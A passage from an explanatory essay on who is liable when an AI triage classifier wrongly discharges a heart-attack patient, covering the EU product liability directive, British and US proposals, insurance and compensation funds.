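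The vendor is still not liable for every wrong score. Nobody is entitled to expect a classifier that never misses a heart attack, since doctors miss some too. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so a court would have to compare the classifier with doctors or with other products. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the man could not win just by showing that a rival's classifier would have kept him in hospital.

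### Whom the man can sue

Suppose the hospital is in an EU country that has adopted the new rules, and that the vendor first sold the classifier in 2027. The man's heart damage is a personal injury, which the directive covers. These are the businesses that could owe him compensation:

| Business | When it is liable | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a company that sells the product under its own name | Whenever the defective product causes the damage | The vendor |
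| Maker of a defective component | If the component made the product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to it | The developer that trained the network |
| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | The EU firm that brought in an American vendor's classifier |
| Fulfilment service provider, which stores or ships goods | If the EU has no importer or authorised representative for the product | Unlikely for software |
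| Distributor, and some online platforms | If nobody above is identifiable in the EU and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month | A reseller |
| Anyone who substantially modifies the product | If the manufacturer did not control the change | A hospital that retrains the network |

The hospital is missing from most of this table because it is not liable under the directive merely for using a defective classifier. The man would have to sue it under national rules on negligence or medical malpractice. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.5 might make the hospital a manufacturer, but probably not if the vendor supplied the cut-off as an adjustable setting and considered such changes in its risk assessment.

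The data supplier's liability is uncertain. A component can be intangible, so a set of patient records might count as one. But information is not a product, and the finished network does not contain the records themselves.

If the vendor and developer are both liable, the man can collect full compensation from either. The vendor can't reduce what it owes him by blaming the nurse. If the developer was a small company when it supplied the network, the vendor may have agreed not to reclaim the money from it. Such an agreement protects small software firms without reducing the man's compensation.

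### What he must show to get evidence

A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The man has his discharge papers, his later diagnosis, and a heart specialist who can testify that jaw and back pain are known warning signs. That should be enough, so he largely avoids a problem American claimants often face, which is needing a company's evidence to justify asking for it. The court then orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can restrict who sees trade secrets and require the vendor to present the material in an understandable form. The vendor may also have to compile new documents from what it holds.

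The order covers only evidence at the vendor's disposal. A vendor that overwrote the version that scored him no longer has it, and may be able to say it disclosed everything it could. A recital helps by treating a product that lacks legally required logging as breaching safety rules, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

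He may also need the hospital's log, but the directive leaves evidence from third parties to national law. German courts can order third parties to disclose evidence too, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Third parties may refuse to reveal their trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if they do. German courts can also appoint an independent expert to examine source code or training data, while only the other side's lawyers have access to the evidence.

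### The presumptions

The directive leaves the burden of proof on the man but provides five shortcuts, and the vendor may rebut each of them:

| What has to be shown | What the court presumes | Would it help the man? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Yes, if it withholds its test reports |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Perhaps, under the rules on medical devices |
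| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | A defect | Probably not |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The causal link | Yes, once he has established a defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Yes, and this is his best route |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The family in the shopping centre could use this presumption, because a cleaning robot that drives into a stroller has obviously malfunctioned, whatever went wrong inside it. The presumption works much better for robots and vehicles than for models whose mistakes look like ordinary answers, such as an incorrect score of 0.31.

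The last presumption applies if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The European Union's recitals include machine learning and having to explain the inner workings of an AI system among the reasons for such difficulties. The man has to argue that proof is excessively difficult and show that a defect or a causal link is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the classifier works or how its design makes his case harder to prove.

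He could do so with test results. His expert counted 60 missed heart attacks where the vendor had reported 12, which makes a defect likely. The vendor would have to rebut this with stronger evidence than an overall accuracy figure.

Causation is also easier for him to prove than in a negligence claim, where his chance of being kept in hospital was only 43.2 percent, partly because the vendor might not have found or corrected the fault. Here it doesn't matter what the vendor would have done, so he only has to compare the defective classifier with a corrected one, which had a 60 percent chance of keeping him in hospital. Many European countries ordinarily require a much higher probability than that, so he would fail there without a presumption. With one, 60 percent may be enough to count as likely.

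The directive doesn't define "likely", though. In countries such as Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing a probability above 50 percent, this presumption may add very little. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a group representing business interests has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The presumption of causation also requires an "established" defect, and it is unclear whether a defect the court has only presumed qualifies.

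Even with this help, the man must prove his injury and show that the hospital discharged him because of the score. He also needs evidence that a defect is likely, which means paying an expert. The vendor can reply that his heart would have suffered the same damage if he had stayed in the hospital, or that the hospital would also have discharged him based on a corrected classifier's score.

### The vendor's defences

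A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. For software, the directive largely removes this defence. A vendor that can still send updates still controls the product, and it is liable if a defect comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the classifier becomes less accurate because a nearby clinic closes and the hospital's patients change, the vendor could be liable for not updating the classifier, even though it worked well when sold.

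The most important remaining defence covers development risks. The vendor is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter what the vendor's own engineers knew. It applies for as long as the vendor controls the product.

In the blood pressure example, nobody thought to check whether the classifier marked down patients whose reading ended in zero, but any engineer could have found the problem by changing 121 to 120 and running the record again. If a defect counts as discoverable whenever a known test would reveal it, this defence will rarely protect the maker of a neural network, since anyone can run any input through the network. A vendor would argue that there are too many possible tests and that a fault is discoverable only if somebody had a reason to look for it. Accepting that argument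 would revive much of the old dispute about foreseeability. Member states may remove the defence under certain conditions, and Finland will continue to do without it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

### Harms that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely economic loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination on their own. People whom a hiring model rejects because of their age, or who are refused a loan because of a faulty credit score, therefore have no claim under the directive, even if they can prove the fault. They have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national rules on fault.

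Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an investment firm that loses money because of a bad appraisal model cannot. If a Black patient is sent home because of a biased triage classifier and has a heart attack, he can claim for the injury but not for the discrimination. Other Black patients who waited longer because of the same bias but were not physically harmed receive no compensation under the directive.

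The directive therefore closes the main gaps identified in the 2022 study for people injured by a product. It does much less if the product was sound but the people using it were careless. If the cleaning company had set the robot to run too fast among shoppers, the family would have to prove the company's negligence under national law.

### Which countries have adopted it

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to change their laws. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to Reed Smith. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as having finished and Lithuania as having started. Reed Smith's count is more convincing because the firm cites the Lithuanian act by date and number. Germany published its law on 27 October, which brings the total to at least four.

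Other countries were running late. In November, a committee of the Swedish parliament backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Irish government said it would meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December. The UK's agreement with the EU also requires Northern Ireland to adopt the rules.

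A patient in a country that is late to implement the directive can't simply rely on it against a private vendor, because directives bind states. He could ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, or sue the state for the delay. The national laws implementing the directive will also differ somewhat, although it is meant to prevent that. Finland and Sweden, for example, planned to require only difficulty in proving the case, not "excessive" difficulty.

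### The fault rules that Europe withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside this law. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI. It would have covered claims against anyone at fault, including a hospital, for any damage that national law compensates, including some economic loss and discrimination.

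Its central rule would have required a court to presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused a model's output if the claimant established three things. He had to prove that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused his harm. For the man with jaw pain, this would have removed most of the 43.2 percent problem. If he proved that the vendor had carelessly left out a test, the vendor would have had to show that the test would not have changed his score.

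The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Businesses had argued that the AI Act and the new product directive were enough.

Italy has since adopted something similar. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026. When there has been a breach of the AI Act and damage, Italian courts presume that the breach caused the damage unless the defendant disproves it. They can also order the defendant or a third party to disclose logs and documents on risk management and human oversight. If the defendant refuses without good reason, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. The decree doesn't impose strict liability, and a company like the triage vendor has few duties under the Act to breach until December 2027. But the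 decree covers a claim against the hospital, which the product directive generally doesn't.

### The British proposals

Great Britain still uses a 1987 law based on the old European rules. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. The Law Commission's *Product liability* lists provisional proposals, including treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government would then decide whether to propose a new law.

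The most original proposal, for cases that are exceptionally hard to prove, would make the defendant choose between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50 percent, and trying to rebut a presumption of defect, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) adds that the claimant would need an arguable case based on facts that are not fanciful, a test that seems easier to meet than the European requirement that a defect be likely.

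If the man's damages are £600,000 and causation is not in dispute, the vendor can accept the defect and pay £300,000. If it thinks it has a 30 percent chance of disproving the defect, fighting would cost it £420,000 on average, so it accepts. At 70 percent, fighting would cost £180,000 on average, so it fights. The vendors most likely to take the discount are therefore those with the weakest defences, and their victims receive half of what they lost. A court could adjust the discount, and half is much better than nothing for a claimant who could not have proved the defect. But the Law Commission only asks for views on a presumption of causation and does not propose one, so the man could win on the defect and still lose the case because he cannot prove causation.

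The proposals also include seven principles for identifying a defect. Under one, a product is unsafe if it posed a materially greater risk than other products available at the time with comparable or greater benefits. That would help the man if a rival sold a safer classifier, or if a hospital could have bought a readable scoring rule that worked as well. Under the European directive, the existence of a better product does not by itself make a product defective.

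Neither reform stops companies from passing the cost along. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that large AI developers are far too free to pass liability on to the deployers of their systems, who are often less able to prevent harm.

### Proposals in the United States

American product liability law comes mainly from state courts, which have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but that preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts.

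Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. A deployer could be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain documentation and keep it up to date. If such a law covered the triage classifier, the man might have a claim only against the hospital, even if the hospital could not have found the fault. However, the developer's documentation might help him prove what the hospital should have known.

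The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. Mark Geistfeld, who proposed judging self-driving cars by the record of the whole fleet, leads the project. The project's principles will not bind any court, but the institute's 1965 summary of tort law helped spread strict product liability across the states.

### Can strict liability deter what nobody can foresee?

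The usual argument for strict liability is that the party best able to bear a loss should bear it. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes the Law Commission's version, which is that manufacturers can generally absorb losses better than individual consumers and spread them through insurance or higher prices, and that injured people struggle to obtain evidence.

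Bathaee argued in 2018 that the threat of liability can't lead a company to take the right precaution if nobody can foresee what its black-box model will do, because the company doesn't know what that precaution is. He also doubted that insurers could price such a risk, and feared that only large companies could bear it.

The best reply is that liability affects how much a product is used as well as how carefully it is made. The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) makes this argument. A company that takes reasonable care pays for the accidents that still happen under strict liability but not under negligence, so only strict liability gives it a reason to count them when it decides how widely to sell.

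Suppose the triage classifier saves a hospital 20 dollars of staff time per patient. Its mistakes cause an average of 1 dollar of harm per patient with cuts and sprains, and 100 dollars per patient with unexplained pain. If the vendor and the hospital have both been careful, neither pays for this harm under negligence law, and the hospital saves money by using the classifier on everyone. If the vendor must instead pay for the harm and charges accordingly, the hospital will keep the classifier for cuts and sprains and send patients with unexplained pain to a doctor, even if nobody knows why the network fails on them.

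This works only if the vendor's prices reflect each hospital's risk. If the vendor charges every hospital the same annual fee, a hospital saves nothing by keeping risky patients away from the classifier. The example also assumes that the vendor pays for every harmful mistake, whereas the European directive makes it pay only for harm caused by defects. If a court decides that the classifier was as safe as people could expect, the patients bear the remaining harm.

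Bathaee's concern about large companies is stronger. A vendor with many customers can predict its yearly losses fairly well, but one that sells to a single hospital could go bankrupt from liability for two heart attacks. Insurance could solve this if small vendors can buy it.

### How insurers treat AI

An insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are, but not what causes each one. If 40 hospitals each score 20,000 patients and each miss an average of one heart attack a year, at $600,000 per miss, the expected loss is $24 million a year, or $30 per patient. If the misses are independent, the hospitals will together miss more than 60 heart attacks in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer can plan for the losses.

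But all 40 hospitals use the same network, and one bad update could make them all miss ten times as many heart attacks. The insurer would then owe 240 million dollars in a year when it expected to owe 24 million. Insurers have more reason to worry about this than about opacity itself. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that an executive at the insurance broker Aon had said insurers could cope with a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars at one company, but not with one AI provider's mistake that led to thousands of claims at once.

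According to the same report, several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use optional standard clauses, written by an industry body, to remove harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. These clauses concern systems that produce text, images or similar content, so they would probably not affect a triage classifier, though an insurer's own broader exclusion might.

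Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered policies on the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses if a model does worse than expected, for example if its accuracy falls well below its initial level. Insurers can therefore price some AI risks from measured performance, without explaining any decision. These products are too new to show whether insurers would survive a single fault that affected thousands of customers.

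The European directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a patient could win a case against a vendor that can't pay. Italy's decree lets a claimant ask whether the defendant is insured and then sue the insurer directly, up to the limit of the policy. The German parliament has asked its government to consider both compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers and a privately funded compensation fund.

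### Paying from a fund

The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of defective products when no business is liable or the liable businesses cannot pay. A fund could go further and compensate people whom nobody wronged, such as a man sent home because of a classifier that was carefully built and used. According to the European Union's recitals, some member states already compensate people harmed by medicines that are not defective.

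The best-known example of such a fund is the American programme for vaccine injuries. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several manufacturers to stop making it. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, which is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. The tax on a measles, mumps and rubella shot is therefore 2.25 dollars. Injured people must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They claim against the government in a special court procedure and don't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

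A table lists injuries and time limits for each vaccine. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For injuries outside the table, the claimant must prove causation. Many cases settle without a finding on causation because both sides want to avoid the cost and risk of a hearing. The agency that runs the programme states that about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. An award therefore doesn't show that a vaccine caused the injury, although people often cite the award totals as evidence that it did.

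A table for triage classifiers might list a heart attack within three days of a discharge based on a low score. This would spare the man almost every problem of proof, but the fund would also pay people whom a doctor would also have sent home. In the earlier example, where the classifier caused 100 of 300 injuries, the fund would pay $180 million when the classifier had caused $60 million of harm. The vaccine programme keeps its costs down partly by capping awards for pain and suffering at $250,000, a limit that Congress set in 1986.

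Funds also weaken the incentive to make a product safer. Vaccine makers pay the same tax whatever their safety record, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars claims over defective vaccine design. Strict testing before approval makes up for some of this with vaccines, but most AI systems go through no comparable testing.

Suppose ten vendors of triage classifiers each cause 24 million dollars of harm a year and split the cost of a compensation fund equally. If one vendor halves its misses, it prevents 12 million dollars of harm. The total falls from 240 to 228 million, so the vendor's one-tenth share falls by only 1.2 million. If the improvement costs 5 million, the vendor has no financial reason to make it. The vendor would have a reason if the fund charged each vendor for its own misses, as many employers' insurance schemes do for workplace injuries,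 but someone would then have to count the misses, and vendors would dispute the count.

A fund could also pay patients first and then sue the vendor, because the directive lets someone who has taken over an injured person's rights bring the claim. A fund that had paid 300 patients would have all their records, so it could compare patients with and without chest pain far more reliably than the man could with his single case.
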